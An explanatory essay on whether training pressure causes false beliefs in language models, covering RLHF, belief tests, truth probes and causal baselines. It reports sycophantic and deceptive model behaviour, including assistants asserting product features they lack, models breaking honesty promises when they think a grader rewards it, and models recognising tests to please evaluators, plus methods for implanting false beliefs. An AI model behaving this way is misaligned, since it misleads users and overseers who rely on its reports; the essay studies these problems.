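# What it means for a model's false belief to be caused by training pressure

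## What is being claimed when training is blamed for a false belief?

A large language model is a program that produces text. Developers train it by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its output scores well on some measure. Trained models state many falsehoods, often in a confident tone, and a common explanation is that raters liked a certain kind of answer during training, so the model came to believe it. This is a causal claim about a belief, and whether it is true depends on which stage of training the speaker means, whether the model treats the falsehood as true or merely says it, and what alternative training the speaker has in mind for comparison.

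### The stages of training

In pretraining, the first stage, developers feed the model a very large collection of text, and it learns to predict the next piece of each document from the pieces before it. The model receives a larger penalty when it gave a low probability to the piece that came next, whether or not the text is true. The result is the base model, which continues a document in the same manner as it began.

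A base model copies some of its errors from its training text, since any collection that large contains misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that other errors would arise even if every sentence in the collection were true. Their proof uses a base model to sort valid statements from invalid ones, by checking whether it gives each statement more than a certain probability. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that would let this sorter tell true statements from false ones, so it must often fail on them. The model generates errors at roughly twice the sorter's failure rate or more. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear there exactly once, a base model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. This bound holds for models that fit their training text well. A model that answered "I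 don't know" to every question would avoid these errors, but it would be useless for predicting text.

Fine-tuning is all the later training that turns the base model into an assistant. It usually starts by training the model to imitate example answers. The model picks up the style of these examples and any mistakes in them. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows how far training on text alone can change what a model treats as true. The researchers had one model write 40,000 documents that presupposed a falsehood (for instance, that bakers commonly bake cakes at 450 °F rather than 350 °F), mixed them with an equal number of ordinary web pages, and fine-tuned an assistant on the mixture. Afterwards, the assistant typically relied on the falsehood in tasks where it was only indirectly relevant, such as writing code for a smart oven, and defended it in argument. Blatant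 falsehoods, such as an inverse cube law of gravity, held up less well. This training used no raters or rewards, so training can cause a false belief without reward.

Training by reward usually follows. In the common version, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback or RLHF, raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A separate program, the reward model, learns from many such choices to give any answer a score, so that the chance of raters preferring one answer to another rises with the difference between their scores. The developers then adjust the assistant towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, build their analysis on the ideal end point of this process:

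new probability of an answer = old probability × e^(β × reward) ÷ Z

Here β is the strength of the training pressure, and Z rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. Suppose a confident answer and a hedged one start out equally likely, the confident one scores one point higher, and β is 2. The odds in favor of the confident answer become e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1, so the model gives it 88% of the time.

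The formula multiplies the probability that the starting model gives each answer. An answer with zero probability stays at zero whatever its reward, so even a falsehood that reward made common depends partly on the earlier stages of training. The formula also describes only the model's answers, so a model that gives the confident answer 88% of the time may or may not have come to treat it as true.

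Reward introduces error wherever the score tracks something other than truth, as it can when answers express doubt. For *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), researchers ran answers to questions about capital cities through a public reward model. Plain answers averaged 4.03, answers with a marker of certainty 0.82, and hedged answers −1.86. The human choices used to train that reward model also leaned slightly against hedges, which appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Markers of certainty were also slightly more common among the rejected texts, so these raters penalised doubt without favouring expressed certainty. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) reports a more direct bias, with every reward model tested preferring answers that state high confidence. Automatically graded tests can also discourage models from expressing doubt. Of ten popular benchmarks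 that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so on those nine a guess never scores worse than admitting ignorance.

Some falsehoods do not come from training. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) lists inference, when the finished model is run, as a source of error alongside pretraining and fine-tuning, and an error introduced then may not reflect a belief.

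### Belief, report, pressure and baseline

As a working definition, a language model's belief is what it treats as true across contexts. To find evidence of a belief, one can test, as Slocum and colleagues did, whether the model reasons from the claim in other tasks, keeps the claim when challenged, and represents it internally as it represents ordinary knowledge. This definition applies whether or not models have minds. It resembles the pragmatic notion in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), under which an observer who knows what a system believes and wants can make reasonable guesses about what it will do. The paper also warns that a model's beliefs change easily with the prompt and that models readily treat a description of a situation as a cue to role-play.

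A report is what the model says is true. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) calls an answer truthful if what it says is true, and honest if it gives what the model considers most probable. A model with a false belief can therefore be honest and still say something untrue.

Training pressure is the tendency of a training objective to favor some contents over others, whether or not they are true. Without a qualifier, the term refers to pressure from reward in fine-tuning.

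Anyone who calls such pressure a cause also makes a counterfactual claim about what would have happened under a different training, called the baseline. There are many possible baselines. Friedl and colleagues break a training strategy down into an objective, a procedure for building the dataset, and an algorithm that updates the model, and a developer could have changed any of these. "Without that reward" might mean no reward stage at all, or the same stage with different raters, and the model could hold the belief in one case but not the other.

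### An assistant that overrates itself

In a hypothetical example, a medical assistant believes its answers are right 95% of the time, but the true figure is 80%. Its pretraining text contained a lot of praise for the accuracy of AI. During fine-tuning, raters preferred confident answers to hesitant ones. The model never received a record of which of its medical answers had turned out to be right.

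Real models make errors of this kind, at least in programming. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from three families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks before attempting it. Every model overestimated its success rate. In a further experiment, the models could see how their earlier attempts had gone. Only some became less overconfident, and all remained overconfident to some degree. The experiments don't show what caused the overestimates, because they compared each model's predictions only with its results, not with the predictions of the same model trained differently.

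### Three claims in one sentence

Someone who says that training made the medical assistant believe something is making three claims. The belief claim is that the model has the belief and does not just produce the words. The counterfactual claim is that it would have lacked the belief under some other training. The content claim is that the pressure worked through the content of the belief, meaning that training favoured a high estimate of the model's own accuracy, or confident talk in general, and the model ended up with the belief as a result.

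Blaming training for a false belief involves claims about what the model believes and about what caused it, and either can be wrong on its own. Suppose an assistant's internal states and decisions all fit a figure of 80%, and it says 95% only when a user asks. The claim that it believes the 95% figure is then false. Reward may still have caused the assistant to report 95%, and done so because of the report's content, but that would explain what the assistant says rather than what it believes.

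The counterfactual claim fails if the praise in the pretraining text would have been enough to produce the belief. Raters may have rewarded confidence thousands of times, each time pushing the model towards the belief, but the model might have held it just as firmly if they had been neutral. A model's beliefs about itself add a complication because training changes the model as well as its beliefs. If the assistant was right 95% of the time until a round of fine-tuning damaged its medical knowledge, then training made its belief about its accuracy false but did not cause it to hold that belief.

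The content claim is the easiest to overlook. Suppose the raters rewarded short answers and had no view on confidence. To save words, the assistant stops listing the ways a diagnosis could be mistaken, and without those lists its estimate of its own accuracy rises to 95%. It would not hold this false belief if the reward had not depended on length, but no part of the training favoured a high estimate. A developer who looked for raters who preferred confidence would find none, and the belief would remain if more modest raters replaced them but still preferred short answers.

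### Explanations and repairs

Three explanations compete for the assistant's 95%. From outside they look alike, because in each of them the user reads the same number.

- An ignorance error is a false belief that a model holds because it lacked the evidence or the ability to get the matter right. The assistant never saw its record and took its figure from text that praised AI.
- A motivated distortion is a false belief that a model holds because training favoured its content for reasons other than its truth. Raters went on rewarding confidence until the assistant treated the high figure as true.
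- Sycophantic reporting is saying what the listener wants to hear while representing something else as true. The assistant represents 80% and says 95%, because raters liked to hear it.

"Motivated" means that the training favoured a particular content. It does not imply that the model wishes for anything. Sycophantic reporting is narrower than sycophancy as many researchers use the word. Shapira and colleagues, for example, count any agreement with a user's false view as sycophancy, whatever the model believes.

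Which explanation is correct matters in practice because each calls for a different repair. An error caused by ignorance calls for more data, in this case the missing record. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) studies a related repair, training a model to predict, before it answers a question, whether its answer will be correct. The paper notes a risk that this training will alter the ability the model is learning to assess.

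The appropriate fix for a motivated distortion is to change the reward. Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring scheme for evaluations that a developer could also use as a reward. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold stated in the question. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. An assistant that answers every question would gain an average of half a point per question if it is right 95% of the time, but lose one point per question if it is right 80% of the time. The scheme therefore penalizes overconfidence that the raters had rewarded. It also gives the model information about its mistakes, so success with it would not by itself show that the old reward caused the distortion.

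Neither repair works for sycophantic reporting. The assistant already has the right figure, so its record would teach it nothing, and a penalty for wrong medical answers does not apply to what it says about itself. It needs training for honest reports, which Friedl and colleagues show is difficult. If the raters make mistakes that a model can learn to predict, a fully capable model earns the most reward by saying what the raters will think rather than what it believes. The same paper also proves that flawless feedback during training does not guarantee honesty if the raters would err on some questions outside training and the training does not distinguish an honest model from one that predicts its raters.

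## Does the model believe the falsehood or only say it?

When the medical assistant tells a user that it is right 95% of the time, it may or may not believe the figure. Researchers test for belief by asking about the claim without pushing the model towards an answer, arguing against the claim, checking whether the model reasons from it in other tasks, and reading the model's internal activations. All four tests can mislead, and training makes them harder to interpret because raters may have rewarded the same behaviour that a test treats as a sign of belief.

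### Neutral questions

A person who lies under pressure may tell the truth once the pressure is removed. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to language models. Each of its 1,500 examples starts from a proposition with a known answer, such as a claim about the US poverty rate in 2020. A "pressure prompt" puts the model in a situation where a false statement would serve some purpose. Separately, the researchers ask about the same proposition three times in neutral terms, and they add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. A second language model identifies the position each answer takes. If the neutral answers agree, that position counts as the model's belief. If they conflict, or the model doesn't know, it counts as having no belief.

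On this test, a model lies when its statement under pressure contradicts its belief, and it is inaccurate when its belief contradicts the known answer. Many earlier honesty tests mixed the two up, so a model could look more honest just by knowing more. Among the early-2025 models that Ren and colleagues list, the share of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60).

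MASK's pressure prompts never offer fake evidence, because a prompt that announces new findings might change the belief it is supposed to test. Training can also change a model's beliefs, and on a larger scale. MASK assumes that the pressure comes from the prompt, so that a neutral prompt removes it, but a model carries the effects of its training into every conversation, including those with neutral prompts.

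If reward has changed the medical assistant's belief about its own accuracy, the assistant states the changed belief when asked a neutral question. MASK then correctly scores it as honest but inaccurate, although the score doesn't show why the belief is false. If reward has changed only what the assistant says, it may still answer 95% to the neutral question, because the raters who liked confidence were scoring answers to ordinary questions with no special pressure in the wording. MASK would then record a sycophantic report as a belief. Asking five versions of the question does little to prevent this error if the assistant has learned to give the same answer to all of them.

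### Challenge and reasoning

Slocum and colleagues set a stricter test for belief. They trained models on documents that presupposed a falsehood, and they also gave a copy without this training the same falsehood in its system prompt, the instructions a developer places ahead of a conversation. For each falsehood, they used the most effective of 20 prompts written to be as convincing as possible.

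The prompted model and the document-trained models both reasoned from the falsehood. For the claim about baking cakes at 450 °F, the researchers asked about safety rules in commercial kitchens, or for a rough estimate of what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment, and checked whether the answer assumed a hotter oven. When the researchers challenged the falsehood, the prompted model often gave it up, while the document-trained models mostly kept it. The researchers told the model that it had learned something false and should reason from first principles, asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the falsehood, and had a second model argue against it for four turns. In a separate experiment with a document-trained reasoning model, thinking longer before answering made almost no difference.

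Reasoning from a claim is, on its own, weak evidence that a model believes it. A model can accept a premise for one conversation and work out what follows, as a student does in an exam question about a frictionless pulley. Defending the claim when challenged is better evidence, but treating it as evidence assumes that a model gives up only claims it does not believe.

The assumption that a model will defend what it believes often fails. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) placed a claim in a model's earlier answer and then wrote "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." One fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B defended only 35% of the ordinary truths it had apparently asserted. A model that gives way this often doesn't necessarily disbelieve the claims it drops. The rate at which a model defends falsehoods is therefore informative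 only when compared with the rate at which it defends truths.

Whether a model seems to believe a falsehood also depends on how it is challenged. Slocum and colleagues trained a model to accept an inverse cube law of gravity. The model used the law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that claimed it. If belief is what a model treats as true across contexts, this model had at most a partial belief. A researcher who ran only one of the two tests would have reported either that the model believed the law or that it didn't.

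The opposite error occurs when a model passes the tests because someone trained it to. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to believe any fact a developer put inside a special tag in its prompt. They trained a small model on documents about false facts, with each document preceded by its fact in the tag. Their main measure was the share of answers in which the model acted on the fact without mentioning where it came from. On simple questions about facts that were new to the model, this share rose from 9% before training to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

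They then added a reward for acting on the fact and never citing the tag. Scores on some of the belief tests rose further. But the researchers warn that this makes the tests harder to trust, because the model was now trained on something very close to what they measure. It could learn to hide the source of a claim without believing it any more than before. Ordinary preference training can create the same problem by accident. If raters like an assistant that stands by its answers and never hedges, then its steadfastness when challenged partly reflects their preferences.

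### Reading the activations

Because behaviour can be trained, researchers also look inside. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, the numbers that the model computes as it processes text. To build a truth probe, a researcher collects short statements whose truth is known, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and feeds them to the model. For each one the researcher records the activations at a chosen layer, usually at the last piece of the statement. In the simplest version, the average activations for the false statements are subtracted from the average for the true ones:

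truth direction = average activation on true statements − average activation on false statements

A new statement counts as true for the model if its activations lie far enough along this direction. Other versions fit a logistic regression to the same data. Either kind of probe needs to be tested on topics absent from its training data, since a probe that has only learned which cities are in France won't work on other topics.

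The method assumes that the human labels match what the model treats as true. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) disputes this. If the town of Bissau never appeared in a model's training data, a statement about Bissau is neither true nor false for that model, but a two-way probe must still classify it as one or the other. The labels may also coincide with something other than truth. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that truth probes capture an overlap between facts and widely accepted human beliefs, because pretraining text comes from people, and *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) raises a similar worry about commonly held beliefs. A probe that responds to commonly stated opinions could pick up the praise of AI in the medical assistant's pretraining text and mark "AI is right 95% of the time" as true, regardless of what the assistant treats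 as true about itself.

A probe whose output differs from the truth is useful here if it differs because it tracks the model's own judgement. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) offers some evidence that probes can do this. It trained probes on standard true and false statements, then applied them to answers that models had produced themselves. The probes' output could differ from whether an answer was correct, but it helped predict whether the model would retract that answer.

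A probe might also track how likely a sentence is to be written. True sentences are usually more probable than false ones, so the two are hard to tell apart on ordinary data. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) separated them in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They showed Llama 3.3 70B a series of questions with wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewarded wrong answers, so that the model came to expect another wrong one. Then they checked whether each probe still ranked right answers above wrong ones. A score of 1 means that it always did, and 0.5 is chance. Several published probes did poorly, and one scored 0.399, worse than chance. A plain truth probe of the kind described above scored 0.982, so at least on this test it was not just measuring likelihood.

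The same probe failed a different test badly. The researchers asked simple questions such as "What is 7+6?" and told the model to put its answer in square brackets. They then gave it a right answer in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. The truth probe scored 0.070, which means it ranked the wrong answer in square brackets above the right one in 93% of comparisons. A version adapted to the chat format scored only 0.105. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements seem able to pick up whether an answer follows instructions.

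This weakness matters for falsehoods that reward has encouraged, because a rewarded falsehood is the answer that training asked for. If a probe responds partly to "this is the answer I am supposed to give", it may classify the falsehood as a belief when the model is only complying. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) argues that a probe fitted on cases where the truth and the prescribed answer coincide cannot tell which of them it has learned, and that the problem will show up only in cases where the two differ. Von Klinski and colleagues built a new probe on that principle, adding questions where the instructions demanded a false answer. It scored a perfect 1 on all three of their stress tests, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because they had designed the training data with those tests in mind. It also scored 0.976 at picking out true answers after the model had been told to play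 a flat-earther or a medieval physician, a task the probe had not been trained on.

There may be other confusions that nobody has tested. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, an earlier lie detector passed all three stress tests almost perfectly but scored 0.171 on the same role-play task.

Slocum and colleagues found that standard truth probes rated falsehoods in the system prompt as true, although the model abandoned many of them after a few turns of argument. A stricter probe, trained to tell implanted falsehoods from real knowledge, caught most of the implanted ones and missed only the most plausible. But they found that this probe responded partly to how normal or surprising a text seemed. The synthetic training documents contained more words for surprise than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may have detected their style, which is not evidence that the model disbelieved their claims.

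Sutradhar and Roger tried a method that needs no labelled statements. They translated activations from the middle of the model into the words they pointed towards, and counted words such as "false" and "mistaken". When the text asserted a false fact from the tag, the original model's activations produced many more of these words than usual. The trained model's activations showed no such increase, and looked about the same for false facts as for true ones. The method therefore found no sign that the trained model was repeating something it took to be wrong.

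### What preference training did to a shopping assistant

In the studies that measured both, fine-tuning often changed what models said more than what they treated as true. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest case involving reward. The model acted as a shopping assistant and could see a table of product features, while the customer could see only the prices. The customer wanted a particular feature, and the researchers varied whether the table listed it as present, listed it as absent or left it out for the cheapest product.

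After preference training aimed at immediate customer satisfaction, the assistant claimed more often that the product had the feature. When the table didn't list the feature, the share of answers making this claim rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. When the table showed that the product lacked it, the share rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The training achieved its aim, since more than 80% of answers received the top satisfaction rating afterward.

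To find out whether the assistant had come to believe its sales talk, the researchers asked it multiple-choice questions about the same features and took the probability it gave to the first piece of each answer as its degree of belief, p. They recorded its claim to the customer as y, with 1 for "true" and 0 for "false", and defined an index of indifference to truth:

index = 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between p and y

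Suppose the assistant gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it asserts the first two and denies the others, the correlation between its beliefs and its claims is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it also asserts the third, the correlation drops to about 0.65 and the index rises to about 0.35. A consistent liar who denied the first two and asserted the others would also score 0.01, because the index measures whether claims depend on beliefs and ignores the direction of the relationship. After preference training, the index rose by 0.285.

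A rise in the index doesn't by itself show that the assistant's beliefs stayed the same. If it had become convinced that every product had every feature, its probabilities would all be near 1, and with so little variation, their correlation with its claims could fall and raise the index. Liang and colleagues therefore also looked at claims at each level of belief, and found that after training the assistant made positive claims much more often even where it gave them a low probability. They conclude that it had become more uncommitted to reporting the truth than confused about it.

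Whether answer probabilities measure belief is debatable. The probability of the first token of a multiple-choice answer is a kind of numerical report. It depends on how the model handles multiple-choice questions, and preference training could change it without changing anything deeper. If the probabilities and the claims had risen together, we couldn't tell whether the belief had changed or the model had just started giving its sales talk in the quiz too. Their divergence is more informative, because an assistant that would say anything to please would probably have answered the quiz the same way, unless the quiz drew on something the training had left unchanged.

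The study has two limits as evidence about false beliefs in general. First, the facts were in the prompt, so it tested beliefs about something the assistant had just read. A belief that a model absorbed in training, like the medical assistant's view of its own accuracy, can't be checked against a table in the prompt and might change more easily. Second, Liang and colleagues call the "before" model a "base LLM" and label it Llama-3-8b, which leaves open whether it was the raw pretrained model or already had some training as an assistant. The figures therefore show what a round of preference training added to that model, but not how much of the original 20.9% came from pretraining.

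### Reports that follow the grader

If a model's report can change while its belief stays the same, something other than that belief must be affecting the report. One candidate is the model's view of whoever is scoring it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that used reward to improve its abilities and included no safety training.

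They made two copies of each version and trained them on opposite sets of synthetic documents. According to one set, the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then got a coding task they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. For a version from late in the run, the copy taught that the grader rewards finishing broke the promise 87% of the time, and the copy taught that it rewards honesty did so 9% of the time. For a version from earlier in the run, the figures were 40% and 24%. Both early copies broke the promise much less often than that version had before the document training, perhaps because both sets of documents made the model think more about honesty.

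The design gives unusually good evidence about causes, because the two copies started out identical and differed only in the documents they read. The gap of 78 points must therefore come from those documents. The gap grew from 16 points over the run, but a comparison of two versions can't show which part of the training was responsible. The test measured broken promises, not statements about a disputed fact, and its percentages are not a rate of lying in the o3 that OpenAI released. Still, the results undermine the idea of a neutral question. If a model's honesty depends on what it thinks a grader wants, then a question with no pressure in its wording is neutral only if the model doesn't suspect that it is being graded. Højmark and colleagues found examples of models that recognised a test of this tendency and chose the answer they expected the testers to approve.

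Sycophantic reporting can therefore be based on a separate belief. The medical assistant, for example, believes quite accurately that its raters like high numbers.

### What stays the same inside

Studies of activations help explain how training can change what a model says without changing what it believes. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base models with their fine-tuned versions in two small model families, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They computed the truth direction separately in each version and found that it was almost the same in the base and fine-tuned models. A probe trained on the Llama base model classified statements in the fine-tuned versions about as well as probes trained on those versions, with differences of less than four percentage points on all six sets of statements.

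A probe can find information that the model never uses, so they also tested whether the direction affects the model's answers. Adding it to a model's activations while the model judged a false statement pushed the answer towards "true", and subtracting it did the reverse. The base model's direction worked on the fine-tuned model about as well as the fine-tuned model's own. However, the direction linked to refusing harmful requests differed sharply between the base and fine-tuned versions, so the method can detect a change when there is one.

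A truth direction can stay fixed during fine-tuning while a particular claim moves along it from "false" to "true", so the result doesn't show that fine-tuning leaves beliefs unchanged. Du and colleagues used simple statements about cities, translations and chemical symbols, which ordinary fine-tuning doesn't push a model to revise. A claim that raters had strong feelings about might behave differently.

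Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, separates what a model represents from how it turns that representation into an answer. The study asked six base models and their fine-tuned versions whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Probes could tell the two kinds of text apart well, but the models' own answers failed to do so and often got them the wrong way round. Fine-tuning made the answers worse, with an average drop of 0.34 in d′, a statistic that is zero when the answers fail to distinguish the two kinds of text and negative when they reverse them.

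Fine-tuning helped with negated statements. In every model, probes could detect almost perfectly whether a sentence such as "The city of Paris is not in France" was true, yet several base models failed to use this information in their answers. Their fine-tuned versions did. So fine-tuning can make a model's answers reflect what it represents, or stop them from doing so.

Another experiment shows that this takes little training. Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to a set of fine-tuning data. The model became better at judging newspaper and textbook passages but began giving reversed answers about chat messages, even though nobody had rewarded wrong answers there.

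A gap between a probe and an answer is therefore not enough to show that a report is sycophantic. Laubrock's models mistook AI texts for human ones, though no rater had asked them to. Their activations contained the information needed to tell the texts apart, but the models failed to use it properly when answering. Such a model may not "know better", since a classifier can extract a property from the activations that plays no part in anything the model does. To call a false report sycophantic, one needs some evidence that the model uses the truth elsewhere, for instance in its decisions, and that the listener's wishes explain why its report differs.

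### When the belief moves too

Sturgeon and colleagues compared different ways of changing a model and how far the effects of each extended. They worked mainly with Llama 3.3 70B and used falsehoods that people of a certain period believed, such as the claim, which Darwin would have accepted, that light travels through a substance called the luminiferous aether. They trained the model in two ways for each of 15 historical characters. In the lighter version, the model learned to imitate 300 answers given in character. In a longer procedure called character training, it also learned to prefer in-character answers to its own usual ones and trained on descriptions of itself written as the character.

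In the third method, the researchers trained the model on bad medical advice, which had nothing to do with history. Such training is known to produce emergent misalignment, where a model trained on harmful answers in one narrow area also behaves badly on unrelated subjects. For this method, they tested 13 kinds of claim, including denials of historical atrocities.

The probe readings are on a scale where 0 is the model's average for false statements and 1 is its average for true ones. The probe was retrained for each model because fine-tuning can rotate the truth direction.

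| Training | Movement of falsehoods towards "true" | Defended when challenged | Used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating a character's answers | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | 0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Bad medical advice (emergent misalignment) | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The lighter training seems to have changed what the model said rather than what it believed. After this training, the model claimed to be the character in 98.4% of answers about its identity, but what it represented as true hardly changed. It dropped most of the character's false beliefs at the first challenge, often while staying in character. It was not simply yielding to every challenge, because it defended claims 64.9% of the time when they were true in the character's time and are still true.

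The results in the other two rows are harder to explain as the model saying things it doesn't believe. Character training made the model defend period beliefs far more often than other falsehoods on the same topics (62% against 13.5%). It also increased the model's willingness to deny modern truths by 37.5 percentage points. After training on bad medical advice, the model defended the test's false historical claims more often than ordinary truths (56% against 35%). That training didn't include the historical claims, so if the model did come to believe them, the belief was a side effect.

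The rows are not strictly comparable. In the last one, the 0.28 movement covers only the historical falsehoods, while the 56% and 82% cover all 13 kinds of claim. The paper reports 0.124 in one place as the rise from before to after training, and in another as the gap between period beliefs and similar falsehoods at a layer in the earlier half of the model. That gap was 0.201 at the later layer the researchers used for emergent misalignment. None of this reverses the contrast with light training, but the exact differences between the rows deserve little weight.

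Sturgeon and colleagues accept that their probes may track likelihood or coherence. The stress tests of von Klinski and colleagues give a more specific reason for caution, since a model trained to play Darwin is complying when it affirms the aether. Von Klinski and colleagues also object that the probed statements were in the user's message, so the model might never have made them itself. Sturgeon and colleagues report that placing the statements in the model's own answers did not change the results much. They also found that, in the lightly trained models, a claim's probe reading correlated weakly (0.21) with whether the model defended it when challenged. Claims one standard deviation below the average probe reading had about a 7% chance of being defended, compared with about 27% for claims one standard deviation above. Each test therefore measured much that the other did not.

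In all of these experiments, the "before" model had already gone through Meta's fine-tuning, and the new training mostly used example answers. The experiments show that later training can change what a model treats as true, as Slocum and colleagues also found with implanted documents, but they don't measure how often training on raters' preferences does this.

For the medical assistant, the strongest evidence would come from decisions that depend on its accuracy without mentioning it. An assistant that believes it is right 80% of the time should refer doubtful cases to a doctor more readily than one that believes it is right 95% of the time. It is reasonable to say the assistant believes the 95% figure if its referrals fit that figure, if it defends the figure about as firmly as ordinary medical facts, and if a probe that can distinguish what it holds true from what it says out of obedience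 gives the same result. Ignorance and motivated distortion would both produce this pattern, and testing only the finished assistant cannot show what it would have believed after different training.

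## Which alternative training is the model compared with?

Even if the medical assistant passes every test for belief, the claim that training pressure caused the belief needs a baseline, and "without the pressure" could describe more than one. The developer could have stopped after pretraining. They could have kept the fine-tuning but hired raters who didn't care about confidence, or who checked each answer against the patient's eventual diagnosis. They could also have kept the pressure and shown the model its own track record.

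### Obesity, water and well-defined causes

Epidemiologists, who study the causes of disease in populations, have argued about a similar problem for almost twenty years. Hernán and Taubman (2008), in *Does obesity shorten life?*, objected that the many studies estimating how much obesity raises the risk of death never specified what they were comparing obesity with. A study might compare people with a body mass index (weight relative to height) of 30 with people at 20, but a person could get down to 20 by several methods, and the risk of death could differ depending on the method. Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce (2016), in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, disagree with this objection but illustrate it well. In their example, exercise prevents 100,000 deaths among obese people, dieting 50,000, the two together 120,000, and liposuction none. There is no particular reason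 to choose one of these figures as the number of deaths due to obesity.

According to Hernán and Taubman, such studies violate the consistency condition. A treatment satisfies this condition if people who happened to get the treatment fare just as they would have if someone had assigned it to them. Knaeble, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Analysis of the Consistency Assumption*, split the condition into two parts: the treatment has no hidden versions, and the outcome that arises naturally equals the one an intervention would produce. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* (2025) explains that versions of a treatment can differ as long as the differences don't meaningfully change the effect.

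*Does water kill?* (Hernán, 2016) shows how easily a causal question can be too vague to answer. Whether drinking fresh water kills people depends on which water they drink, since a mouthful from London's Broad Street pump could kill during the cholera outbreak of 1854. The question must also specify the alternative, because drinking from another pump and drinking nothing have different results. Hernán recommends adding detail until no vagueness that matters is left.

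Training easily satisfies the second part of consistency. The raters' preferences reached the assistant only as scores on answers, so a developer who had deliberately set the same scores would have got the same kind of model. The difficulty is hidden versions, mainly of the alternative training. The developer can look up which answers earned high scores, so "a reward that favoured confidence" describes the actual training fairly precisely. But "no such reward" could mean a reward for hedging, a reward for accuracy, or no reward at all.

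Pearl (2018) doesn't accept that causes need this much specification. In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, his reply to Hernán and Taubman, he argues that obesity has a well-defined effect even if nobody says how to change it. He writes this effect as P(death | do(obesity = x)), the probability of death if nature set obesity to x by the smallest possible change and left diet, exercise and everything else alone. Pearl compares obesity to the air pressure in a tyre. Nobody can change the pressure without changing the temperature, the volume or the amount of air, yet we can still ask how pressure affects the bumpiness of a ride. He agrees that diet and exercise affect mortality differently, but treats those effects as separate quantities.

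Pearl's argument is useful once someone has named a baseline, such as a reward that is neutral about confidence. To get neutral raters, the developer might have to hire new people, who might also prefer shorter answers. That preference would interfere with the comparison, as diet does in a study of obesity. On Pearl's account, the neutral reward still has a well-defined effect, which is the effect of removing the preference for confidence while leaving the raters' other preferences in place.

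His argument doesn't supply the baseline, though. "Obesity = x" specifies a level of obesity, while "without the training pressure" excludes the pressure without specifying what training replaces it. Pearl notes that a partly specified action, such as painting a wall "red or blue", yields a range of values unless one adds assumptions. "Without the pressure" is also only partly specified, so even on Pearl's more permissive theory it gives a range of effects.

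Anyone who names a baseline has to decide how much detail is enough. Vandenbroucke and colleagues object that the causes Hernán and Taubman prefer are as vague as obesity. An hour of exercise can mean boxing or running, running can mean sprinting or middle distance, and a sprint can be 100 or 200 metres. If a causal question made sense only after every such choice was settled, nobody could ever ask one. They add that the means sometimes hardly matter, since drugs that lower blood pressure through quite different mechanisms have largely the same benefit.

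Only experiments could settle whether it matters how a developer creates "a neutral reward". The developer could hire new raters, discard every comparison between a confident answer and a hesitant one, or correct the reward model's scores afterwards. If these methods led to beliefs of 89%, 90% and 91%, "a neutral reward" would be precise enough for a claim about an effect of roughly five points, but if they led to 84%, 90% and 95%, the claim would have to name a method.

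Some baselines are ambiguous however carefully a developer carries them out. *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* (Dong, 2022) gives the example of total cholesterol, one major component of which promotes heart disease while another protects against it. A trial that lowers total cholesterol has no clear interpretation, because the same total can contain different proportions of the two. "Half as much fine-tuning" is ambiguous in the same way. Some of the fine-tuning rewards confidence and some may teach the assistant where it goes wrong, so the result depends on which half the developer drops. Dong adds that a variable may be ambiguous for one effect and not for another. Halving the fine-tuning might predictably make the assistant worse at following instructions, even if nobody could predict its effect on the assistant's view of itself.

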